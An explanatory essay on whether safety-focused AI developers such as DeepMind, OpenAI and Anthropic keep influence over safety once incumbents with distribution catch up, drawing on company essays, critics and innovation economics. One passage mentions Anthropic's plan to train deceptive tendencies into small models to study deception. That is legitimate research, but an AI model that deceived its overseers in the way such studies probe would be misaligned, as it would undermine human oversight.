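# Whether safety-focused AI pioneers keep influence once incumbents with distribution catch up

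## The companies and the question

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the founders of several thought the technology could end in disaster. They reasoned, roughly, that somebody would build powerful AI whatever anyone else did, and that the danger would depend a good deal on how it was built, so careful people should be among the builders. They also thought a careful company at the front could study the most advanced systems directly, show that precautions are practical, and persuade other developers and governments to adopt them.

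A safety-focused pioneer is a company that entered the field early and gave reducing the technology's dangers as a main reason for existing. The usual examples are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compete with incumbents, established firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta that already have huge numbers of customers for other products. Once an incumbent has a good enough model of its own, it can offer the model to those customers. People disagree about whether a pioneer can hold its position against such competition, and about whether holding it would do much for safety.

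### Three pioneers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Hardly anyone would fund it. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that the investor Peter Thiel got half the company for $2 million. Legg, who worried early about where the work might lead, told TIME that he used to test people by raising the timing and dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning a system able to match humans at nearly all mental work), and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, then about $658 million. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, DeepMind made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board to oversee the technology's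 safety, and Google agreed. DeepMind fits the label of safety-focused pioneer more loosely than the other two companies do, because its first purpose was to build general AI and its concern for safety shows mainly in its founders' remarks and the terms of that sale. In April 2023 Google combined it with Google Brain, its other AI lab. Announcing the merger, Google DeepMind (2023) spoke of building AI "safely and responsibly" and of working with Google's product teams to reach billions of people.

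OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). That November, in an email OpenAI has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The company launched in December as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole without having to earn a return, and warned of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". An early version of its mission page gave the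 aim as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits widely.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints that announcement with the wording that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site ends at "as possible", without "safely". The change may have an ordinary editorial reason and doesn't prove anything about motives, but it is a good reason to compare a company's account of its own history with copies kept by others.

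A group of people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Members of the group had already done pioneering work on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers give them more computing power and data, and had led the training of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason Anthropic exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced systems. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, the proof will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic admitted that this research can hasten the arrival of the technology it is meant to make safe, but that too much caution leaves careful researchers studying systems that are years out of date. It first responded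 to this problem by training the original Claude in the spring of 2022 and keeping it for safety research. It released Claude models only once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was meant to go beyond research and reduce the risk from everyone's models, not only its own. He calls the means a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because those practices help them win staff, customers and public trust. Because this is Anthropic's own account, it is excellent evidence of what the company is trying to do but very weak evidence that the approach works.

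Founding statements in general deserve about that much weight. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. If they all said it, the statements can't explain much about why the laboratories later behaved so differently.

### The incumbents and their channels

The incumbents have distribution, meaning existing channels to customers. Microsoft, for example, can add an AI assistant to the Office software that an employer already pays for and its workers already use. A start-up with an equally good assistant has to persuade the workers or their employer to adopt it.

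Each incumbent owns different distribution channels. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, write that the two largest have built AI into their existing products. Google has added its Gemini models to its search engine, the Android phone system, the Chrome browser and its Workspace office software, and Microsoft has added Copilot to Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub. Meta reaches people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon's channel is its cloud business, which rents computing power to companies that can then add AI to their existing contracts. Google and Microsoft also run large clouds. The independent pioneers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have to buy computing power from outside suppliers, and two of the three biggest are these competitors.

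For a while the channels didn't seem to matter much. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underneath modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a mass product. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and, as Chan and colleagues recount, had 100 million monthly users within two months, while Google's first rival product, Bard, did not catch on in the same way. Google later caught up, and Mallaby estimates that its merged laboratory took two and a half years to overtake OpenAI. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Gemini pushing OpenAI into a "code red" at the end of 2025.

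DeepMind is a pioneer that became part of an incumbent. It got its distribution by selling itself to Google, and later spent three years trying to leave. If Google wins, a safety-focused pioneer will in a sense have won too, but that would not necessarily mean DeepMind's founders still decide much about safety inside Google.

### What counts as the frontier, and as influence

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies able to build them. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but is far behind it today. In July 2026, Chan and colleagues named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main frontier companies. Their order changes quickly. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that people had thought Gemini was the best model the previous November, that the best was now probably Claude, and that the answer would be different again in three months.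 With leads that short, it makes more sense to ask whether a company stays near the frontier than whether it is first on a given day.

Influence is the power to change what other developers, customers or governments do about AI safety, as distinct from revenue or fame. Hassabis, the head of an AI laboratory, had this kind of influence in 2023, when he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that he host an international conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak did so at Bletchley Park at the end of that year. But the influence had limits, since by Mallaby's account the meeting started a conversation and produced no concrete result.

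A norm is a practice that most developers follow, or that others expect them to follow, whether or not the law requires it. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors, such as the evaluation group METR, lasting access to the company much like an employee's. This is one company's policy, but it would become a norm if Google, OpenAI and Meta routinely gave such access, or if a developer that refused had to explain why.

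### Five links

With these terms in place, the pioneers' argument comes apart into five claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The company stays near the frontier.
2. It keeps enough customers to pay for staying there.
3. Its position leads other developers to copy its safety practices.
4. It remains safety-focused while it competes.
5. The good it does exceeds any harm from speeding up the whole field.

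Any of these can fail while the others hold. A company can have a superb model and still lose its place because it runs out of money. Axios reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and was testing advertisements ahead of a planned public offering, while DeepMind could draw on Google's cash. Mallaby thinks making these models is "massively expensive and essentially commoditized", because customers who dislike the price of one can switch to another, and he isn't sure OpenAI can last until it breaks even. That is one writer's forecast, and OpenAI had almost a billion users when he made it.

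Even if the money holds out, other developers may ignore the company's example. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's essay *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complained that the essay never explains why other laboratories would take any notice of the company's safety work. Amodei offers an explanation in his 2026 essay: rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, responsible practices attract talented staff whom rivals also want, and detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight. He adds that this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for the others. If he is right, falling behind the frontier would weaken a pioneer's influence without ending it.

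Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not want its models used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by calling the company a supply chain risk, a label that Mallaby says it basically reserves for the Chinese firm Huawei. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby concluded that the head of an AI laboratory has little power to deliver safety, since one or two safe developers don't help much if the other eight are unsafe. A dispute with one customer can't establish something that broad, but it does show that a company at the frontier failed to get its way on a question of safety even though the customer was already using its product.

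The company may also change. Matuschak pointed out that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic did not explain in its essay how they would resist. A pioneer could succeed commercially but become an ordinary technology company, despite the ideals in its founding document. Other developers might still copy it, but this would do little for safety.

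The last claim, about speeding up the field, is the hardest to check, because doing so means comparing the actual world with one in which the company never existed. OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry. Its founders presented it as a more virtuous alternative to Google, and its success then provoked Google into moving faster. When Mallaby visited Hassabis just after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told him, "this is war." Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension here," since a company in the lead can do more to raise others' standards but also accelerates the field. So a pioneer could stay rich, careful and widely imitated and still have made things worse, if the race it intensified did more harm than its example did good.

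The claims aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities doesn't give the probability of the whole argument. For five claims at 80 percent each, that method would give about a one-in-three chance. But customers' money buys the computing power that keeps a company near the frontier, so the first two claims tend to be true or false together. The effort to keep those customers may weaken the company's attention to safety. Most of the claims can also be partly true, as when rivals copy only the cheap precautions.

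The three main views disagree about different steps in the argument. People who favour staying at the frontier believe that a strong position leads rivals to copy safety practices, and that this justifies somewhat faster AI development. Those who expect distribution to decide the market doubt that a company without its own distribution channels can keep enough customers to stay near the frontier for long. Advocates of working outside the frontier companies doubt that a company can reform its rivals by competing with them, or keep its own priorities intact while doing so. They look instead to governments, independent evaluators and public research.

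## The case for staying at the frontier

The case starts from the founders' belief that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so a developer who quits on grounds of conscience leaves the work to people who worry less. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed. Whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If the danger depends on choices like these, it matters which developers are making them.

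This is a reason to build safe models, but one company's safe models don't make anyone else's safer. The rest of the case is about how one company could reduce the danger from models it doesn't build. In 2023, Anthropic's argument relied mainly on research. In his 2026 essays, Amodei put more weight on competition for staff and customers, and on law.

### "Others will build it anyway"

The argument needs three premises: one company's departure wouldn't stop the technology, a developer's choices change the risk, and this company would choose better than whoever took on its staff and customers. The first two are hard to dispute. The third depends on the founders' opinion of themselves, and any founder can think they would choose better. Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company.

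The argument for being at the frontier is stronger for keeping a safety-focused company going than for founding one. A new developer doesn't have to displace an existing one. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, so founding Anthropic added a developer without replacing a careless one. But if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers and customers would mostly go to its rivals.

Amodei also applies the argument to countries. In September 2026 he wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called it reckless to build too fast. He had China chiefly in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on an essay from that January in which he ranked China second to the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." When the newsletter ChinaTalk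 asked how he reconciled his support for restricting chip exports to China with his years of worry about racing, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed". He had just explained that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could stay near the frontier only if it got enough chips.

All this is a reason for some democratic country to stay ahead, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic to lead, since Google and OpenAI are American too and export controls protect an American lead whichever company holds it. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone would assume that the United States could still control AI that powerful. The lead may also be short. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take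 responsibility*, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic first had models of that class in February, so its lead over China in this one dangerous skill lasted about eight months.

In his January essay, Amodei names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the expertise and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't easily check a promise like that, which is one reason his later proposals involve so much outside inspection.

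### Research that needs the newest models

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it thought safety research needed large models in practice, though small ones might be enough in principle. Its reason was that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes acquire abilities suddenly. Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles. In debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge a question too hard to judge alone. A model too weak to notice a flaw in an answer can't do either, so experiments on it reveal little about whether the methods work.

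Researchers also need to know how a safety method's performance changes with model size. A technique that works on a small model and slightly less well on a medium one may fail on a large one, and researchers can't find that out without access to the large model. Anthropic added that a company running such models learns how to put new safety research into real systems quickly, which a research institute may never learn.

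This argument doesn't fit all of Anthropic's own research, because being behind the frontier is an advantage for some of it. To study deception, the company planned to train deceptive tendencies into models too small to be dangerous, and it said it wouldn't do this with models capable of serious harm.

Amodei complicated the argument further in September 2026, when he wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive or plan well enough to be worth the wait. He compared studying their alignment (whether their aims match what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet in 2023 Anthropic was giving the need to study frontier models as a major reason for its existence. The two positions are compatible if being at the frontier in 2023 was mostly a way to be there later, when the models became worth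 studying, but then the early years secured Anthropic's position more than they produced knowledge. And if today's models are, as he puts it, "an almost endless gold mine of insight", there must still be plenty to learn from models that are six months old, so a company in third place could do most of this research.

In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard AI safety might be, and its research matters to a different degree in each. If safety turns out to be easy, the company's work matters less, because catastrophe was unlikely anyway. If safety is hard but solvable, the company's main contribution is finding and spreading safe training methods. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic said its role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. A frontier company's warning would be unusually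 credible in that case, because the company would have seen the dangerous models firsthand and would lose revenue if people acted on the warning. But that revenue would also give it a strong reason to conclude that safety was easy or at least solvable.

### What "race to the top" means

Amodei uses the phrase to mean that the company is supposed to set an example of responsible practice and rely on "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. Because the phrase is easy to misread, he clarifies that he doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI" before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

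A safety-focused company could try to make the world safer by building the most powerful systems first, or by getting other companies to copy its safety practices. These strategies call for different behaviour. A company trying to finish first would gain almost nothing from second place, and would have reason to keep secret any safety technique that also makes models better. A company that wants to be copied has to publish its techniques. It can also do good years before anyone builds the most powerful systems, even if another company ends up building them.

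Critics reply that Anthropic is competing on capabilities as well as safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company pushes its rivals towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company's behaviour reveals a plan to reach, as quickly as possible, the strongest AI it believes it can control, and then to use its lead for alignment research.

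Anthropic's prospectus for investors gives these critics some support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) summarises the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. So Amodei's distinction is best read as explaining where the safety benefit comes from, since it doesn't show that the company is going slowly.

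### How a practice is meant to spread

The simplest route is publication. Anthropic develops a safety technique, shows that it works on a full-sized model and publishes it, and a rival can then use it without repeating the research. The company said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish work aimed at making models more capable, so that the research it spread would mostly be about safety.

Safety work and commercial work are hard to separate in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models better behaved and also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a long-running dispute over whether this was "really" safety research, and said that it was. It also saw the overlap as an advantage, because developers may invest more in alignment work if they learn that it makes their models more valuable. That is a good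 explanation of why rivals would adopt a technique that improves the product, but it doesn't give them a reason to adopt one that makes the product worse.

Recruitment might be that reason. Amodei says that thousands of people have been through Anthropic's hiring, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept for this reason to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. This makes sense, because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to an AI company and can work almost anywhere, so a practice that costs some revenue may be worth it if it stops them leaving.

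But Amodei is describing the success of his own method, and he names neither a practice nor a company. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise X to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. A useful precaution would still work if a rival adopted it because of that misunderstanding, but the rival might drop it after noticing that X wasn't bringing anyone in. A rival could also advertise X without doing much of it, since candidates can rarely inspect a company's safeguards before joining.

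Amodei says only that customers and the press "sometimes" have a similar effect. A bank might choose Claude because Anthropic has tested it for some failure, then ask every other supplier for the same test. Newspapers might ask OpenAI why it doesn't publish a risk report when Anthropic does. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, with many small decisions adding up to strong pressure that people underestimate.

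The comparison also suggests that the pressure should fail where a precaution protects strangers, because markets reward sellers much less for protecting strangers than for protecting buyers. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a terrorist, particularly if the same filter sometimes blocks its own staff. Anthropic has already met this problem. Amodei said that the company's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. In this case the precaution is a commercial disadvantage, so pressure from recruits, reporters or the law would have to outweigh pressure from customers.

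### A stronger voice in lawmaking

If markets won't pay for some precautions, governments can require them, and according to this argument, a frontier company has two advantages in asking for such rules. It can tell legislators that a rule is practical because it already follows the rule. It can also break up the industry's united opposition, since a lobbyist has trouble arguing that a safety test would ruin AI companies when one of the most successful is asking for it. Matuschak had complained that Anthropic's 2023 essay never explained how the company would relate to governments, and Amodei's later writing supplies much of that explanation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so slow that he takes a day to say hello, implying that somebody close to the technology has to hurry them along.

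Amodei's main example is SB 53, California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. In it, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law when supporting it was politically dangerous, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

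An episode in Washington shows both the appeal and the limits of being included when policy is made. In September 2026, Amodei agreed to admit outside assessors to Anthropic. He called them "embedded evaluators" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Later that month, President Trump persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his own. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, so the White House might have wanted evaluators even without Anthropic's example. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Nvidia makes chips, and neither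 it nor Meta was founded to make AI safe, so companies are invited because they are important, whether or not they focus on safety.

An influential company can also push for the wrong policy. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and after it leaked, Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The objections to the draft came from people outside the company, before he made that statement.

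### How close to the front a company must be

Since Amodei admits that a leader speeds up the whole field, it matters how much influence a company would lose by not leading. In a footnote to his November essay, he suggests the loss would be modest, writing that the race to the top "just doesn't work quite as powerfully". A month earlier he sounded more emphatic, telling Calvin that the forces behind the race are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. Constantin wrote in a news report that the strategy only works there, but Amodei didn't say that.

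The two statements are consistent because a company can be at the frontier without leading it. On that reading, a company loses a lot of influence when it drops out of the leading group, but only a little when it slips from first to second. This view is probably correct, and it is a much better argument for staying close than for being first. It conflicts with a remark that Calvin's list of complaints attributes to Anthropic after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei counted that remark among the things the company could have handled better.

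Being first matters when a company wants to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It could protect people only because nobody else was selling an equally capable model. If a rival had released one in March, the defenders would have lost most of their head start whatever Anthropic did. The leader is also likely to meet a new danger first, so it can give the earliest warning.

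The faster rivals follow, the stronger the argument that quitting would achieve nothing, because others would build the technology anyway. But a leader also gains less time by waiting, which weakens the case for staying in the lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to spend on safety. If that is right, being first would add little time for safety work, the one benefit that clearly requires first place.

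Most of the other mechanisms depend on a company being near the front. Good researchers want to work on strong models, so a company far behind would lose few candidates over matters of conscience, and hiring the rest would worry nobody. Customers have to think the product is good enough to buy. Legislators are more likely to listen to a company that could lose something by following the proposed rule. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, also depends on being near the front. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way, and a company with nothing to slow down has little to offer in those negotiations.

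Some of the work needs neither position. Anyone can publish a safety technique that works on small models, campaign for export controls or draft a law. Amodei's own plan depends on evaluators such as METR, which doesn't build frontier models.

One good reply to the suggestion that Anthropic should settle for a comfortable second place is that a small gap may not stay small. Amodei believes that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. If better models help their owner build even better ones, the company in second place could fall further behind until it is no longer near the front. Staying close would then take nearly as much speed as leading, unless the companies agreed to slow down together. This may be the strongest reason for his turn towards pacing, and it makes the "real tension" he describes worse than in 2023.

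### Predictions that could prove it wrong

Patterns in Anthropic's behavior over several years are harder to explain away than single events, almost any of which can fit both its supporters' and its critics' views. Supporters can see a safety measure as principled, while critics can see it as marketing. Amodei himself points out that people could find an ulterior motive for each costly decision he lists.

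| Part of the case | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier research | The company makes safety discoveries that older or smaller models couldn't have yielded | Outsiders make the same discoveries on older models |
| Publication | Rivals adopt published techniques even when they cost money or annoy users | Rivals adopt only those that improve the product |
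| Recruitment | Rivals change a practice after losing candidates over it | Rivals change their job advertisements and little else |
| Customers and press | Buyers demand safeguards that protect other people | Buyers move to suppliers with looser safeguards |
| Lawmaking | Laws pass in a stronger form because the company supported them | The company's proposals weaken laws that would have passed anyway |
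| "Others will build it" | When one company holds back, rivals soon reach the same capability | One company's restraint slows the whole field |

Timing alone can't show that one company influenced another. If Google adopts a precaution six months after Anthropic, it may be copying Anthropic, or both may be reacting to the same accident, or a new law may be about to require it. The most persuasive case would be a rival adopting an expensive precaution when there had been no recent scandal and no law was expected, with people inside the company saying it acted because it had lost staff or feared losing them.

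The lead changes every few months, which provides another test of Amodei's account. If he is right, rivals should copy Anthropic somewhat less when Claude falls behind the best model and far less if the company drops out of the leading group. If rivals copied Anthropic just as readily when it was in third place, the company would have had much less reason to speed up the field by trying to be first.

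## The case that distribution will decide the market

A pioneer needs paying customers to remain near the frontier, and some economists and industry analysts doubt those customers will stay. They expect a better model to win business only until an incumbent has one that is good enough. After that, they expect most people to use whichever AI comes with the software they already have.

### Who profits from an invention

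In 1973 EMI, a British company that also made records and films, introduced the CAT scanner in the United States. It was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. Within six years EMI had lost the market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Godfrey Hounsfield, an EMI engineer, shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979, the same year that collapsing scanner sales drove EMI into a takeover.

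In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, the economist David Teece uses EMI to explain why inventors often lose to imitators. The outcome depends mostly on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to profit from it. EMI's scanner was so complicated that hospitals needed training and repairs, which EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. Once EMI's scanner was on the market, they could work out how it functioned and build their own.

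Some inventions, like the formula for Coca-Cola, are hard to copy, while others are almost impossible to protect, like the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. An inventor with good protection has time to build a sales force or hire somebody else's. An inventor without it has to compete with firms that already have a sales force, and the profit tends to go to whoever controls the asset that is hardest to get. Factories that can make running shoes are easy to find, so their owners have little power over a shoe designer. But heart pacemakers were easy to imitate and needed specialised marketing, so the companies with the best access to that marketing won.

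Teece also argues that while an industry is still working out what its product should look like, firms compete on design, and complementary assets such as factories and sales channels don't matter much. Once one design wins, firms compete on price, and those assets become critical. A pioneer should therefore look strongest early on, so its early success is rather poor evidence against the theory.

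### How well the theory fits AI

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies Teece's theory to AI and finds that patents protect AI models poorly, while secrecy protects them better. A company can hide its training data and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and its engineers know many tricks that nobody has written down. But engineers can take that knowledge to other companies, and weights can leak. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

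Competitors have kept copying quickly since then. Chan and colleagues point out that Anthropic pioneered tools such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and that OpenAI and Google adopted the same tools within months.

If secrets don't last, complementary assets should decide who wins. Azoulay and colleagues list six:

- computing power for training
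- the capacity to serve a model to its users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Distribution matters when companies serve models to users, because a company that owns a browser or a messaging app can make its own model the default there. It can also use a user's location or browsing history to improve the answers. The economists expect a few firms to control the underlying models while newcomers mostly build applications on top, as they do on smartphones.

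A pioneer with well-tested safety procedures may have an advantage with regulators, and strict safety laws could strengthen whichever companies already comply. But Google can hire safety researchers too. Safety work protects a pioneer's market position only while customers or the law demand it and richer rivals haven't caught up. Those rivals will catch up if the "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, succeeds.

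*Old Moats for New Models* makes a stronger case that a few firms will dominate than that those firms will be today's incumbents. Its forecast favours the incumbents if the six assets stay important. The economists acknowledge that the decisive assets may not be visible yet, in which case newer companies could come to own them.

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent frontier models, and he knows of no mechanism that would give one of them a lasting lead. Chatbots lack the network effect that kept Windows ahead, when people bought it because it had the most software and developers wrote for it because it had the most users. Evans argues that most people use ChatGPT too lightly to notice how it differs from its rivals, and that when products look alike, competition shifts to brand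 and distribution. He thinks this is already happening with Gemini and Meta AI.

Evans also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them while they compete. The four biggest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and had announced at least $650 billion for 2026. He says raising that kind of money may buy a pioneer only "a seat at the table".

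Anthropic has not run short of money so far, despite having no other business to fund it. According to Mowshowitz, its October 2026 prospectus shows $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, but also about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

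### How a worse product can win

Suppose a pioneer's assistant is worth $35 a month to a customer and costs $20. The company that makes the customer's office software then adds its own assistant at no extra charge, which is worth $20 a month to the customer. The customer gains $15 from the pioneer's product and $20 from the bundled one, so they choose the bundled one, even though the pioneer's is worth 75 percent more.

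In general, if the pioneer's product is worth P, the bundled product is worth B and the pioneer charges c, the customer chooses the pioneer only when P − c > B, or equivalently P − B > c. The pioneer's advantage has to be worth more than its whole price, which is a much harder test than being better value for money. Here the advantage is worth $15 and the price is $20.

The pioneer could cut its price to $14 and win the customer back. But if it rents its computing power and spends $16 a month serving this customer, it would lose $2 a month on every such customer it won. The incumbent might spend only $10, because it owns its data centres, and it can recover the $10 from the profits on its office software, which economists call cross-subsidy. If the incumbent later raises the price of the whole office suite by $5, the customer pays the extra $5 whichever assistant they use, so the bundled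 one still wins unless they're willing to give up the suite.

Defaults affect the same calculation. A default is whatever a customer gets without choosing, and replacing it takes effort, such as comparing products or persuading the IT department to approve one. That effort acts like an addition to the pioneer's price. Switching costs have the same effect on any firm trying to win a competitor's existing customers, so they favour the firm that won those customers first. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013), a summary of marketing research, says that high switching costs help pioneers for this reason, while cheap imitation helps later entrants. AI pioneers may well face cheap imitation.

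### Is AI like the browser market?

Netscape, whose browser lost to one that Microsoft gave away with Windows, is the usual warning for AI pioneers. Chan and colleagues think the resemblance is real, because in both cases an upstart surprised a much richer company, which then used its other products and its capital to offer something of similar quality for less. They also found important differences, some favouring the pioneers and others the incumbents.

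| | Browsers in the 1990s | AI in 2026 | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each extra use | Almost nothing | Computing power and electricity every time | Companies with their own chips, clouds and other profits |
| Products per person | Usually one | Often several | Pioneers |
| What the products do | Much the same thing | Different strengths in coding, writing and research | Pioneers with a speciality |
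| Cost of leaving | Lost bookmarks and saved form entries | Low for consumers, higher for businesses that have built a model into their work | Whoever signs up the business first |
| Pace of improvement | Roughly yearly releases | New models within months | Whoever has the best model, until the next one |
| Know-how | Mostly in the product | Largely in a small group of researchers who can leave | New companies, and rich ones that can hire whole teams |

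The cost of each use matters most for bundling, and Chan and colleagues make a good argument that it favours integrated companies. When one company owns the data centres and another sells the model, each adds its own profit margin, and the customer pays both. Google makes its own chips and runs its own cloud, so it can charge a single margin. It also has more bargaining power with outside suppliers because it can supply itself instead.

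But the same cost weakens the comparison with Netscape, because it makes AI harder to give away. Microsoft could hand out a million more browsers for almost nothing. An AI agent that spends hours planning, writing and correcting a program uses computing power the whole time, and a company that put its best agent into every office subscription could face an enormous bill. So incumbents will probably bundle cheaper models, or ration the good ones, and leave the most demanding work to products that people pay for separately.

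Evans also argues that Microsoft's win in the browser market turned out not to matter, because other companies built the products that made the internet valuable. The same could happen with chatbots. Model design seems fairly settled, since most models still descend from the transformer, but nobody knows what the main AI products will look like in five years. On Teece's account of timing, distribution shouldn't be decisive until the form of those products becomes clearer.

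### When quality is worth the price

The bundling rule compares an advantage in dollars with a price in dollars, so percentages don't matter. Suppose the pioneer's assistant is worth $400 a month to a programmer and the bundled one is worth $300. The pioneer's product is now only a third better, down from 75 percent, but the advantage is still worth $100 a month, so the programmer will pay $20 for it, or even $90. A small difference in quality can therefore sustain a business if the work is valuable enough.

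Microsoft owns GitHub, where a great many programmers keep their code, and it launched an AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, there early. Copilot had about as good a distribution channel as a coding tool could have. Yet by mid-2025, according to Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, start-ups such as Cursor and the model makers' own coding products had overtaken it.

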